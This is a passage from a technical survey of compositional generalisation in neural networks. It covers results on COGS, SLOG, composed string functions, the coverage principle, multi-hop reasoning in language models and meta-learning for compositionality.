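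Kim and Linzen's Transformer scored 96% on ordinary held-out sentences and 35% on the 21 special types. It averaged about 41% on the 18 lexical types and scored 0% on each of the three structural types (the moved modifier, and deeper nesting of clauses and of prepositional phrases). An LSTM scored 2% on one of the structural types.

When Kim and Linzen gave the Transformer 100 training sentences for each word like "hedgehog" instead of one, its lexical average rose to about 73%, but its structural scores stayed at zero. This is unsurprising, because more sentences about hedgehogs contain no information about modifiers of subjects, but it shows that a network can get much better at filling templates without getting better at building structures. Making the network nearly five times larger didn't help either.

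Lexical generalisation was close to solved within two years. Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers*, compared the published systems:

| System | 16 lexical types | Modifier moves to subject | Deeper clauses | Deeper prepositional phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Linzen's Transformer, 100 examples | 77% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BART, a pretrained transformer | 99% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
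| AM parser | 100% | 78% | 100% | 99% |
| LeAR | 100% | 93% | 100% | 99% |

(The table leaves out two lexical types with proper names, which were harder.) BART scored 83% overall. A system that got everything right on the 18 lexical types and everything wrong on the other three would score 18/21, or 86%, so the average almost completely hides BART's failure on those three.

The last two systems are built to combine parts. In the AM parser, a network gives each word a fragment of meaning and determines how the fragments connect. Fixed operations then join the fragments, either by filling an open slot or by attaching a modifier. The same operation attaches "on the table" to "cake" whether "cake" is a subject or an object.

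BART's mistakes look like the result of filling the wrong template. It interpreted "the baby on a tray in the house screamed" roughly as "the baby screamed the tray on the house", putting the words into the familiar order of subject, verb and object even though "scream" takes no such object. Even when Weißenhorn and colleagues gave BART the correct syntax tree with each sentence, its structural scores hardly changed.

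### How much of the gap is real?

Part of the failure comes from the format of the COGS formulas. Modifiers in training always follow the verb, so the network never has to write "nmod" with an early position number such as x1. It might process the sentence's meaning correctly and still be unable to write that string. *ReCOGS* removes such details and keeps the meanings. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (Bruns, 2025) reports that a small Transformer trained from scratch on one version averages 89% overall. It scores only 20% on the moved modifier, so changing the format closes some of the gap but leaves most of it.

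To find out what it takes to pass, Bruns also wrote a transformer program by hand using 19 flat patterns, such as "noun phrase, verb, noun phrase". The program has no rule for building a phrase out of smaller phrases. An extra rule for prepositional phrases skips any noun after a preposition when the program looks for the verb's subject or object. The program scored 92% on the moved modifier and 100% on deeper nesting.

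Flat patterns can handle deep nesting in COGS because each new phrase attaches to the end of the sentence. In "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced", the program can write the formula one clause at a time. So a high score on COGS doesn't prove that a system builds trees, and the conclusion that structural generalisation requires structure-aware parsers is too strong. Most trained networks fail these nesting tests, even though a modest extension of template filling would be enough to pass them.

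Bruns's program also suggests how the trained networks work. Without the skipping rule, it would mistake a noun inside the prepositional phrase for the subject. That mistake predicted 96% of one class of errors in the trained Transformer. Lake and Baroni's 2023 meta-learning network also fails on new structures, scoring more than 99% on the lexical types and 0% on the structural ones.

### SLOG: seventeen kinds of new structure

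*SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) kept COGS's three structural types and added 14 more. Some involve relative clauses, as in "the cat that froze smiled". Others involve questions whose missing item belongs to a distant verb, as in "What did Emma say that the cat found?"

SLOG also tests centre embedding, where one clause sits in the middle of another:

"Eva saw the mouse that the cat that the dog chased held."

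In the phrase "the mouse that the cat that the dog chased held", the dog chased the cat and the cat held the mouse. The nouns come first and their verbs follow in reverse order, so a reader has to keep the cat in mind until reaching "held". Flat patterns that finish one clause before starting the next don't work here.

The training set has nesting of depths 0 to 2 and depth 4. The test set has depth 3 and depths 5 to 12. Depth 3 is new, but the sentences are no longer than those in training, so it separates new structure from sheer length. These are selected results, in per cent:

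| Test | Transformer from scratch | T5 | LLaMA | AM parser | Learned local rules (2026) | Fixed directed rules (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases, depth 3 | 99 | 93 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Prepositional phrases, depth 5–12 | 13 | 17 | 21 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Clauses, depth 3 | 55 | 61 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| Clauses, depth 5–12 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 100 | 100 | 65 |
| Centre embedding, depth 3 | 0 | 64 | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
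| Centre embedding, depth 5–12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.5 | 100 | 99 |
| Prepositional phrase on subject | 0 | 1 | 29 | 58 | 0 | 95 |
| Relative clause on subject | 0 | 0 | 30 | 56 | 5 | 52 |
| All 17 types | 27 | 41 | 40 | 71 | 67 | 91 |

T5 and LLaMA are transformers that were pretrained on large amounts of text before training on SLOG. They easily handled prepositional phrases nested to a depth that the training examples skipped, but did badly when the nesting went just beyond the greatest depth in training.

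The networks might have failed because they had never seen modifiers at early positions, so Li and colleagues also added phrases such as "the cat on the table" to the training set on their own. The Transformer trained from scratch still scored 0% when such a phrase was the subject of a sentence, and T5 scored 1%.

Some gains came from more specific pretraining. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) first trained T5 to rearrange sentences according to their syntax. Two versions of this training raised T5's score on centre embedding of depth five or more by 8 and 14 percentage points.

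The last two columns of the table come from systems that use a pretrained network only to read the words. In *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026), a second, much smaller network updates each word's category using only that word and its two neighbours. It applies the same learned update up to 60 times, so information can travel across the sentence. The training targets were the final categories a parser would assign.

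This network scored 100% at every depth but 0% when a prepositional phrase modified the subject. Greater depth only requires repeating an update the network has already learned, while a modifier to the left of the verb requires that update in a context absent from its training. Depth and position are therefore separate difficulties, although COGS classifies both as structural.

The errors also split unusually cleanly by grammatical pattern. The network got 41% of the questions with modified nouns right. When Wei sorted these 1,000 sentences by pattern, 414 belonged to patterns the network always got right and 586 to patterns it always got wrong. Wei attributes these failures to a lack of questions in the training set, but Li and colleagues' training set includes some, such as "What did Emma see?", so the cause must be narrower.

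The highest score comes from Wei (2026), *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization*. A network gives each word one of 26 categories, and fixed rules do all the combining. A category records whether a word or phrase combines with something on its left or on its right. "On the table" always attaches to a noun on its left, so it has the same category whether that noun is a subject or an object. The system scored 76% with one pretrained model and 91% with a larger one.

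This is a large improvement on the 40% of T5 and LLaMA, but Wei chose the categories by hand, including four for relative clauses and questions, and wrote the rules that join them. The network never has to combine anything. It only has to put each word in the right category, which is much closer to lexical generalisation. Even this was unreliable, with an average score of 65% on deeply nested clauses and a standard deviation of 26 points between training runs.

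### Could pretraining data contain the answers?

COGS was designed for networks that learn only from its training set, so anyone can check that the structure of "the cake on the table burned" is new to them. Pretrained models have also learned from ordinary text, which is full of subjects with modifiers, so only the translation of such sentences into COGS formulas may be new to them. The same applies to the pretrained readers in Wei's two systems.

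A recent language model may also have learned some of the test answers directly, because the COGS files have been public since 2020 and the SLOG files since 2023. A high score from such a model would be hard to interpret unless the test used new sentences and preferably a new notation.

Low scores don't have this problem. LLaMA had surely read many sentences with modified subjects, yet after training on SLOG it translated only 29% of such sentences correctly. But T5 and the first LLaMA are several years old and far weaker than current models, so their scores are little evidence of what language models can do today.

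The text that language models generate is better evidence that broad training helps. Griffiths and colleagues report that about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure found in no sentence of its training text, and that language models mostly follow the rules of grammar in their novel text. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so even an early language model went well beyond stored sentence templates. However, COGS and SLOG test whether a model can work out who did what in a sentence, which is a different skill from writing a grammatical one.

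### Why longer and deeper is harder

Three separate problems tend to occur together when a sentence grows.

In SLOG, the longest training formula has 229 symbols, but test formulas have up to 599. A transformer may therefore never have had to use most of the position codes that the longest test formulas need. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027) describes a transformer that reverses strings of 40 symbols perfectly but is at chance by 50.

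They explain this by supposing that a learner's decisions depend on a position number. For any training length N, there is then another learner that behaves identically up to N and differently afterwards, and no training example can distinguish the two. The same applies to anything else that keeps taking new values as the input grows, such as a count.

A learner can avoid the problem by checking only whether two things match. To reverse a string, it could move a counter up for each symbol it reads and down for each symbol it outputs. At each output step, it looks up the symbol it read when the counter last had its current value. The counter may reach 500, but the learner never uses the number itself, and reversing a string of two symbols already covers every kind of situation it will meet.

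He and Wu built a memory like this and trained only the part that controls it, using strings of up to five symbols. With a larger counter added after training, the system reversed a million symbols without error. This shows that a finite set of examples can be enough, although He and Wu designed the memory that makes it possible.

Better position codes also help ordinary transformers. He and Wu cite work from 2026 in which the position code combines cycles with periods 5, 7, 11 and 13. The combination repeats only after 5,005 steps (5 × 7 × 11 × 13), and the transformers could copy strings up to that length.

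A network also learns when to end its answer. On COGS's deeper sentences, 90% of the errors were answers that ended too early. On SCAN, Lake and Baroni prevented the network from stopping before the correct length, and its score rose from 21% to 60%, so stopping was a large part of the problem but not all of it. Accuracy still fell from 96% for answers of 24 actions to 23% for answers of 48.

A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how much it can compute before it writes each symbol. In a nested expression, the outer rule may need the result of the inner one first. If each level takes one layer, a single pass can't handle more levels than the model has layers. Zhiyuan He's *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (2025) studies nested logic and arithmetic and finds that standard transformers perform poorly when the recursion is deeper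 than in their training data. One suggested reason is that they lack anything like a stack, a memory that returns the most recent unfinished item first.

A lack of layers is probably not what limits networks on COGS. Bruns cites experiments by Jackson Petty and colleagues in which transformers with up to 32 layers scored near zero on the structural types. Extra layers allow more rounds of computation, but these don't help a network that hasn't learned a rule to apply in them.

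Writing out intermediate steps relaxes this limit, as in Smolensky and colleagues' proposal to evaluate a nested expression one round at a time. Each symbol the model writes becomes part of its input and brings another full pass through the layers, so computation grows with the length of the working. This is why Zhou's prompts could overcome SCAN's length split. But longer working also adds more positions, and the model must still choose the right rule at each step.

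### Do people fail in the same way?

People can't follow deep centre embedding either. Limited memory is the usual excuse for this, and Griffiths and colleagues suggest it may also excuse some failures of neural networks.

LLaMA's results somewhat resemble the pattern in natural language, where, according to Li and colleagues, centre embedding rarely goes beyond two levels while nesting at the end of a sentence can go to about five. At depth 3, LLaMA scored 51% on centre embedding and 98% on clauses nested at the end. However, SLOG's formulas for centre embedding are also longer, which may explain part of the difference.

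People and the Transformer reach their limits at different depths, though. Kim and Linzen cite a 1974 experiment by Maija Blaubergs and Martin Braine in which people understood three to five levels of nested clauses at the end of a sentence. The Transformer trained on COGS scored 0% at those depths. Memory should also limit the Transformer less than it limits a listener, because the model can attend to every word of the sentence until it finishes its answer.

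A limit on memory should also make shallow sentences easier than deep ones. The Transformer trained from scratch on SLOG had training examples of centre embedding at depths up to two and at depth four, but it scored 0% at depth three. If it mastered its training sentences, as networks usually do on these benchmarks, it could handle four levels but not three, which no shortage of memory would produce. In the argument from systematicity, a learner with exactly this kind of gap illustrates what is wrong with a store of templates.

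Limited memory is least convincing as an explanation for misreading "the cake on the table burned", because the sentence has only six words and one modifier.

But it isn't certain that people would pass the test that the networks failed, because people hear such sentences as children. Kim and Linzen found 13 declarative sentences with a prepositional phrase modifying the subject in a collection of speech to children, and more than 100 with one modifying the object. The children also heard fragments like "a disk from a game". SLOG's training set includes similar fragments but no modified subjects. Kim and Linzen leave open whether a person who had never heard a modified subject would understand one immediately. A fair comparison would need an artificial language in which experimenters can withhold that structure from people too.

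## Combining known operations in new orders

Sentences like those in COGS and SLOG can be hard for several reasons at once. In a simpler test of rule composition, a network learns several functions, practises applying them in some orders, and then has to apply the same functions in a new order.

To compose two functions as g(f(x)), a network has to hold the output of f in a form that g can take as input. A network may also get the right answer without computing this intermediate result, and many tests do not rule this out.

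### Six functions on strings of letters

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, gave small transformers random strings of six letters and a sequence of functions to apply to them:

| Function | What it does | Result for "canoes" |
|---|---|---|
| shift | replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet | dbopft |
| sort | puts the letters in alphabetical order | acenos |
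| filter | keeps only the vowels | aoe |
| mode | returns the most common letter, or the alphabetically first in a tie | a |
| concatenate | adds a second string, here "planet" | canoesplanet |
| union | does the same but drops repeated letters | canoesplt |

Order often matters. Filter followed by shift turns "canoes" into "bpf", but shift followed by filter turns it into "o".

The transformers were trained on a random 80% of the sequences of a given length and tested on the other 20%. With two functions there are 30 possible sequences, 24 for training and six for testing. Direct models were trained only on final outputs, such as "bpf". Step-by-step models were also trained on the intermediate outputs, so they had to produce "aoe" and then "bpf".

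Direct models appeared to compose string functions, getting a large share of the unseen sequences of four to six functions right. Pruthi and colleagues then replaced the string functions with six random letter substitutions, each of which swaps every letter for another according to a fixed table. Direct models now got 0% of the unseen sequences right at every length from two to six functions, although they had mastered the training sequences and could apply most of them to new strings. Step-by-step models stayed near perfect. Transformers with 12 layers instead of three gave much the same results.

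### Different sequences, same function

The string functions are easier because different sequences of them can give the same result. Sorting a string doesn't change its most common letter, and sorting a single letter does nothing, so "sort, then mode" and "mode, then sort" always give the same answer. A model trained on one can pass a test on the other by treating it as the same task.

Pruthi and colleagues call this composition equivalence. Two sequences F and F′ are equivalent over a set of inputs S if they give the same output for every input in S. The equivalence class of F is the set of all such sequences:

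[F]ₛ = {F′ : F′(x) = F(x) for every x in S}.

Some sequences of operations give the same result only for certain inputs. "Filter, then mode" and "mode, then filter" both turn "canoes" into "a". For "boxier", the first gives "e", but the second gives nothing because mode returns "b", the alphabetically first letter, and filter then removes it as a consonant.

Even design choices that look harmless can create equivalences. In one version of the experiment, the researchers padded sequences to a common length of seven with a function that returns its input unchanged. With this padding, direct models were nearly perfect even on the random substitutions. The padding can go in any of seven places among six functions, so every real sequence has seven equivalent versions. If a random fifth of the versions go into the test, the chance that a test item has none of its six other versions in training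 is 0.2⁶, or about one in 16,000. On average, 4.8 of the six are in training, and direct models needed to see about four or five versions of a sequence to get the rest right.

To measure the effect, Pruthi and colleagues varied the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in training. These are the results for six string functions:

| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | Accuracy of direct models |
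|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 60% | 22% |
| 70% | 45% |
| 100% | 78% |

The effect is strong, but equivalence may not explain all of it. The researchers linked any two sequences that agreed on at least 1% of strings and treated each connected group as one class. This puts the 720 sequences into only 14 classes, and two members of a class may rarely agree. Members of a class also tend to end with the same functions, so leaving a class out of training removes most examples of a particular ending. With a stricter threshold of 95%, direct models score 84% even when training and test supposedly share no classes, because many near-equivalents remain. The random substitutions are cleaner evidence because they don't involve grouping sequences.

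Pruthi and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B, a pretrained language model, on predicting the output of computer programs. They used nine programming problems, each with six solutions that compute the same function in different ways. When they included four of the six solutions in the fine-tuning data, the model became much better at predicting the output of the other two. When they left all six out, it improved only slightly. Replacing the programs' names with random strings didn't change this pattern. However, the solutions differ in many uncontrolled ways, and training on some of them also gives practice with the same kinds of inputs and outputs. They don't claim that the solutions' equivalence is the only cause of the improvement.

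They propose calling a test sequence new only if its overall function is new. This is the same precaution as checking whether a learner already has the template "x blicket zup y" before using "dax blicket zup fep" to test rule composition.

### Why writing out the steps helps

Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, found a similar contrast between step-by-step and direct models. Their transformers applied five letter substitutions in a row, with five options at each position, giving 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences. Step-by-step models needed to train on about 100 of these to handle nearly all of them, while direct models failed to generalise even after training on 2,000.

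The likely reason is that a direct model has to apply every function in a single pass through its layers. To compute g(f(x)), it needs f in an early layer and g in a later one. To compute f(g(x)) as well, it needs a second copy of each function in the opposite order. Ordinary training doesn't force these copies to match, so practice with f in one layer may not help with f in another. A step-by-step model can use the same copy each time, because every intermediate result it writes becomes a new input. Ramesh and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist for the direct task too, but training didn't produce them.

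They did find one case in which direct models succeeded. Each task combined one of 25 letter substitutions with one of 25 ways of rearranging the positions, and 250 of the 625 combinations were enough for the model to handle them all. These combinations have different overall functions, so equivalence can't explain the success, and Pruthi and colleagues overstate their case when they say that direct models fail whenever the overall function is new. But neither operation depends on the other's result, so applying them in either order gives the same string. The model only has to fill two slots, one for the substitution and one for the rearrangement.

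Writing out the steps doesn't guarantee success either. When Ramesh and colleagues trained a step-by-step model only on single functions, it couldn't combine them at all. Adding ten combinations to the training data let it start generalising to others in which each function kept its usual position, but combinations with a function in an unusual position were much harder.

Pruthi and colleagues measure this difficulty as a shift in module coverage, where a module is one of the functions. For a sequence of k functions, they compare how often each function occupies each position j in the test and in training:

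D_pos = (1/k) Σⱼ D_KL(P_test(Tⱼ) ‖ P_train(Tⱼ)).

Here Tⱼ is the function in position j, and D_KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, calculated as the sum of P_test × ln(P_test / P_train) over all functions. Suppose sort and shift each come first in half of the test sequences, but sort comes first in 90% of the training sequences and shift in 10%. The first position then contributes 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51 to the sum over positions. This contribution would be zero if the frequencies matched, and infinite if shift never came first in training. A second measure does the same for pairs of neighbouring functions.

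Accuracy fell for both direct and step-by-step models as the positions in the test moved away from those in training. This also explains much of the difficulty with longer or shorter sequences of functions. Step-by-step models did well when the number of functions was close to that in training, but were much less reliable further away, where padding and functions occupied different positions. On the string functions, though never on the random substitutions, they sometimes wrote a wrong intermediate result followed by the right final answer, so even a model that writes out its steps may be using a shortcut.

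Lake and Baroni's meta-learned networks also fail on chains of two rules, as Willkomm and colleagues found.

### The coverage principle

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, look for equivalences inside the inputs of a single task. Their basic task takes three symbols and returns f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃). The network never sees the output of f₁. It is like learning from these examples:

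- Ann, mother, birthplace → Rome
- Bob, aunt, birthplace → Rome
- Ann, mother, job → baker

Ann's mother and Bob's aunt are the same woman, but nobody tells the learner this. The first two lines are a clue, because "Ann, mother" and "Bob, aunt" lead to the same answer in the same context. If the learner treats them as interchangeable, it can work out that "Bob, aunt, job" should give "baker".

Two fragments count as interchangeable if they share at least k contexts in the training data and the outputs agree in all of them. The number k sets how much evidence the learner requires, since outputs may agree by coincidence, as when two women both come from Rome. The coverage of a training set is every input that can be reached from a training example through a chain of such swaps. According to the coverage principle, a learner that relies only on these swaps can't answer reliably for inputs outside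 its training set's coverage.

Chang and colleagues tested this with transformers and random tables for f₁ and f₂. With 50 symbols, accuracy outside coverage stayed at about 2%, which is chance. Within coverage, the networks learned an item sooner when more shared contexts supported it. About 5,000 training examples would have been enough for a learner that needs only one shared context, but the transformers needed about 20,000, out of roughly 61,000 possible combinations of familiar parts.

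A rough calculation shows why the task requires so much data. With n symbols, there are n² fragments (x₁, x₂). In a training set of N examples, each fragment occurs about N/n² times, spread over n possible contexts. Two given fragments therefore share about

(N/n²)² / n = N²/n⁵

contexts. For this to equal one, N has to be about n^2.5. The learner can manage with somewhat less because it can link two fragments through a third. Chang and colleagues prove that the exponent is 2.5 − 0.5/k for k of at least two, ignoring logarithmic factors.

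In the experiments, the data needed grew as a power of the number of symbols. The exponent was 2.26 for two steps and 2.58 for three, so doubling the number of symbols multiplied the data needed by 4.8 and 6.0 respectively. Each further step adds another set of fragments that the network has to recognise as interchangeable. When the network was also trained on the intermediate results, the exponent for three steps fell to 1.76, and the data needed grew at nearly the same rate for tasks with two, three and five steps. Making the network about twenty times larger did not change the exponents.

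A task is harder still when the answer depends on the woman and also directly on the word "mother" or "aunt". "Ann, mother" and "Bob, aunt" still lead to the same woman, but they are no longer interchangeable. On such a task, transformers failed to generalise fully even when they trained on most of the possible combinations. One reached 96% after extremely long training, but it had a separate internal code for the intermediate result in each context. Training on intermediate steps helped but did not solve the problem.

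By discovering which fragments are interchangeable, a learner discovers which fillers fit a slot. The coverage principle therefore describes how far a learner can get by filling templates, and it does not limit learners that can do more. Chang and colleagues used random tables to remove other regularities. If f₁ and f₂ had been the same function, a learner might have applied what it knew about the first step to the second.

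### Large language models

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) made doubts about composition in large language models widely known. The researchers tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list, all of which break down into simple steps. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. After fine-tuning on 1.8 million multiplications, GPT-3 was almost perfect on problems of familiar sizes but failed on larger ones, even when its training included the intermediate steps as well as the answers.

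Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models matched parts of a problem to calculations from their training data. The models also learned patterns that give part of an answer without the whole calculation. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. The researchers also argued that errors build up over long calculations. If each step is right 99% of the time, a calculation with 100 steps is right only 37% of the time.

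These models are long out of date, and the argument about errors assumes that a model never corrects its mistakes. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) write in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* that language models can now solve superhuman tasks but are still unreliable at composing familiar ones.

Composition in a single pass has improved too. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports tests with questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer without first writing down the age. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of questions that combined two facts and 34% of those that combined three, about as expected if each step from one fact to the next succeeds 60% of the time. Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%.

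The models already knew these facts from their training text, where they may have appeared in many contexts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught models, including GPT-4o, invented facts that no earlier text could have combined. The models failed to combine two invented facts in a single pass but could combine an invented fact with a real one. This fits the idea that a model can use a fact as a second step only if it is stored in the right layer, and that a fact learned from a few fine-tuning examples is less likely to be stored there.

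Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, may teach composition better than imitation does. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with language models that already knew two string functions, then used reinforcement learning to teach them to apply one function to the output of the other. The models could then handle unseen combinations and chains of more than two functions. Next-word training on the same data had no such effect.

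*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result for chains of arithmetic problems. Reinforcement learning extended composition to longer chains if the model had first trained on chains of two, but had no effect if it had trained only on the separate problems. The results may conflict because the models had different prior training. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoid this uncertainty by using a small world of rewriting rules, where they know the whole pretraining distribution, and they conclude in favour of reinforcement learning.

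A program can also do much of the composing. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to write code that splits a long input into pieces, passes them to further calls of a language model and combines the answers. A long task then consists of short calls of a familiar kind. After training only on short tasks, the system worked on tasks 2 to 64 times longer, while the same language model without the program improved less. The model still has to find a suitable way to split the task.

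### When more data and larger networks are enough

In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found that plain feedforward networks can learn to combine known parts if they are large enough and train on enough different combinations. In their main experiments, each part is a table of weights. Each task defines a small network whose weights are the sum of a few of these tables, each multiplied by its own strength. The learner receives an input and a description of the task, and has to give the same output as that small network.

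With 16 parts and up to three per task, the learner explained 95% to 100% of the variation in the correct outputs on combinations it hadn't trained on, even when each task was described only by examples. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Larger networks generalised better, even though they have more room to memorise.

Redhardt and colleagues also prove that such a network doesn't need room for every combination. To imitate all the tasks with an error of at most ε, it needs on the order of

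1/√ε + M

neurons, where M is the number of parts. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parts per task, so memorising them would take far more. The theorem shows that an efficient solution exists. Whether training is guaranteed to find it is an open question.

The training data must also include every part, and no group of parts may appear only with one another, because the data would then not determine how that group combines with the rest. Scores fell when some parts were rare in training, but not when a few were very common.

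This evidence is compatible with the zeros that Pruthi and colleagues found. The parts of a sum can be added in any order, and none acts on the output of another. The learner has to work out which parts are present and how strongly, which is closer to filling several slots at once than to applying rules in sequence. A network can become very good at this task through scale without learning to run two substitutions in an unfamiliar order in a single pass.

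The most encouraging theorem for sequences is in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). If each task has T steps with D options per step, there are Dᵀ possible tasks, but a suitable learner needs to train on only about D ln(100DT) of them, chosen at random, to generalise to the rest. With ten options and five steps, that is 86 tasks out of 100,000.

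The number comes from requiring every option to appear at every step at least once during training. After N random training tasks, the chance that a particular option has never appeared at a particular step is at most e^(−N/D). There are DT pairs of option and step, so the chance that any pair is missing is at most DT × e^(−N/D). This bound equals 1% when N = D ln(100DT). Once every option has appeared at every step, the learner can identify each step of a new task from a few examples of that task.

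The theorem assumes that the learner sees the output of every step and gets unlimited examples of each training task, and that the options have distinguishable effects. Abedsoltan and colleagues tested transformers on a task in which two hidden positions in a string of ten bits determine the answer. Without intermediate steps, the transformers did only slightly better than chance on new pairs of positions, however many pairs they had trained on, but with the steps they became nearly perfect. A badly chosen set of training tasks can still prevent this generalisation, even if the set includes nearly all the possible tasks.

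In *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization*, Ahuja and Mansouri (2024) prove guarantees for restricted versions of transformers, recurrent networks and other architectures. The guarantees require less variety in the training data when the network has more built-in structure.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for compositional generalisation, with a proof checked by computer. The network's calculation must have the same steps as the task, and its internal values must correspond one-to-one with the task's intermediate results.

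Li's example has three inputs, each 0 or 1. The first step outputs 1 if the first two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. The second step compares that result with the third input in the same way. Training covers six of the eight possible inputs, leaving out 100 and 110. If the network has one internal value for "different", it treats 100 like 010, which was in training, and correctly outputs 1. If it has separate values for "1 then 0" and "0 then 1", it can still get all six training examples right, but those examples don't determine its output for 100.

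Li's argument that the conditions are sufficient to guarantee generalisation is more informative than the argument that they are necessary. The argument for necessity assumes that a guarantee is possible only if every step of a test item has received the same input in training, or if some equivalent restriction holds, and most of the conclusion follows directly from that assumption. A network that does not meet the conditions may still generalise, but whether it does depends on which of the solutions that fit the training data it finds.

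## Training networks on many small grammars

Many solutions can fit a network's training data, and ordinary training does not favour those that handle new combinations. Lake and Baroni address this with meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), which trains a network on thousands of small languages that use the same words with different meanings. Because the meanings change between languages, memorising them does not help, and the network can do well only by working out each language from a few examples.

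Irie and Lake's *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (2024) uses this idea to explain more generally why neural networks fail. Conventional networks have no direct incentive to combine known parts in new ways, and no opportunity to practise doing so. On this view, researchers have underestimated networks by testing them on a skill that their training never rewarded.

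### One episode, step by step

Training consists of episodes, each with its own language:

1. A program draws a grammar at random, with four colour words and three function words. For each function word, it chooses the number of arguments (one or two), whether each argument can be longer than one word, and how the output orders and repeats the arguments.
2. The program uses this grammar to generate 14 study examples, which pair commands with their answers, and ten new commands as queries.
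3. The network receives a query and all 14 study examples as one long input. It never sees the grammar.
4. The network predicts the answer, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the error.
5. The next episode brings a new grammar. Lake and Baroni used 100,000 episodes and went through them 50 times.
6. In the final test, the weights stay fixed. The network has to infer an unfamiliar grammar from the study examples alone.

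In one episode, "dax" might mean RED and "fep" might triple the word before it. In another, "dax" might triple the word before it and "fep" might mean GREEN. If the study examples in the first episode include "dax", "lug" and "lug fep", the network should be able to turn "dax fep" into RED RED RED.

The network is a small standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights. During training it also has to reproduce the answers to the study examples, which are already in its input. When Willkomm and colleagues left out this copying task, accuracy on new commands fell from about 95% to 69%. Copying probably teaches the network to find the relevant example.

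Goodale and Mascarenhas think MLC is closer to pretraining than to meta-learning. In a common form of meta-learning, a network adjusts its weights to each new task, whereas an MLC network has to learn everything about a new language in context. It therefore can't learn a word missing from its original vocabulary, because it has no vector for that word and no way to acquire one.

### People and the network on the same language

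Lake and Baroni taught one of these languages to 25 online participants. Like blicket, one function word tripled the colour before it. Another put the second colour between two copies of the first, so RED and BLUE gave RED BLUE RED. Like zup, the third swapped the strings on either side of it.

People learned each function word from two examples and then saw commands that combined these words. One colour word appeared only on its own in the examples, like "jump" in SCAN. The study examples stayed on the screen during the test, so poor memory could not explain the errors.

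People got 80.7% of the new commands exactly right. An ordinary transformer that trained only on the 14 study examples got none of them right in any of ten runs, even though Lake and Baroni used the test itself to choose the best point in its training. The MLC network did about as well as people:

| | People | MLC network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
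| One-to-one errors, as a share of all errors | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Order errors, as a share of errors with the reversing word | 23.3% | 13.8% |

A one-to-one error is an answer with one colour for every word, as if the function words were colour words too. An order error is an answer that keeps the colours in the order of the words when the function word should have reversed them.

The network's scores in the table come from answers sampled according to their probabilities. When the network always gave its most probable answer, the best of ten training runs scored 100%.

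The network matches people closely partly because it was trained to make the same kinds of error. In about 20% of the training queries, Lake and Baroni replaced the correct answer with one generated to imitate human errors, and they chose this share to match people's accuracy. Half of the replacements were one-to-one translations, and the other half came from a procedure that sometimes swapped a function word's arguments.

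Roughly the same commands were also difficult for the network as for people (a correlation of 0.79 over the ten commands). But a hand-written model that had the correct rules and made the same kinds of error predicted people's answers equally well. The experiment shows that a standard network can learn to behave like the participants, but it gives no reason to prefer the network to explicit rules with occasional errors.

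The network had a clearer advantage in a second experiment, which had no correct answers. Another 29 people guessed the meanings of seven commands in unknown words, without seeing any examples. Seventeen of them gave each word its own colour and kept the colours in word order. A network trained on other participants' guesses predicted new participants' guesses much better than a hand-written model with the same preferences. This is evidence that MLC can capture varied human habits, but it has little bearing on whether the network can combine rules.

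### What Lake and Baroni did not claim

With Lake and Baroni's method, a query can differ from all the study examples, but they expect a standard network to succeed only if the episode as a whole resembles the training episodes. Their networks failed on the longer commands in SCAN and the new sentence structures in COGS.

They also leave open whether the method would work for the full complexity of natural language. They suggest that practice could improve children's ability to combine words, just as children get better at learning words as they grow up, but they don't suggest that children learn from a stream of artificial grammars.

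Much of the later criticism therefore depends on what counts as "resembling the training episodes".

### How new were the test grammars?

Willkomm and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence, from weakest to strongest: benchmark, behavioural and grammar-level. Grammar-level evidence requires recovering a whole grammar from a network's internal computations. Nobody has yet done this for an MLC network, although researchers have traced how a transformer applies a single function word.

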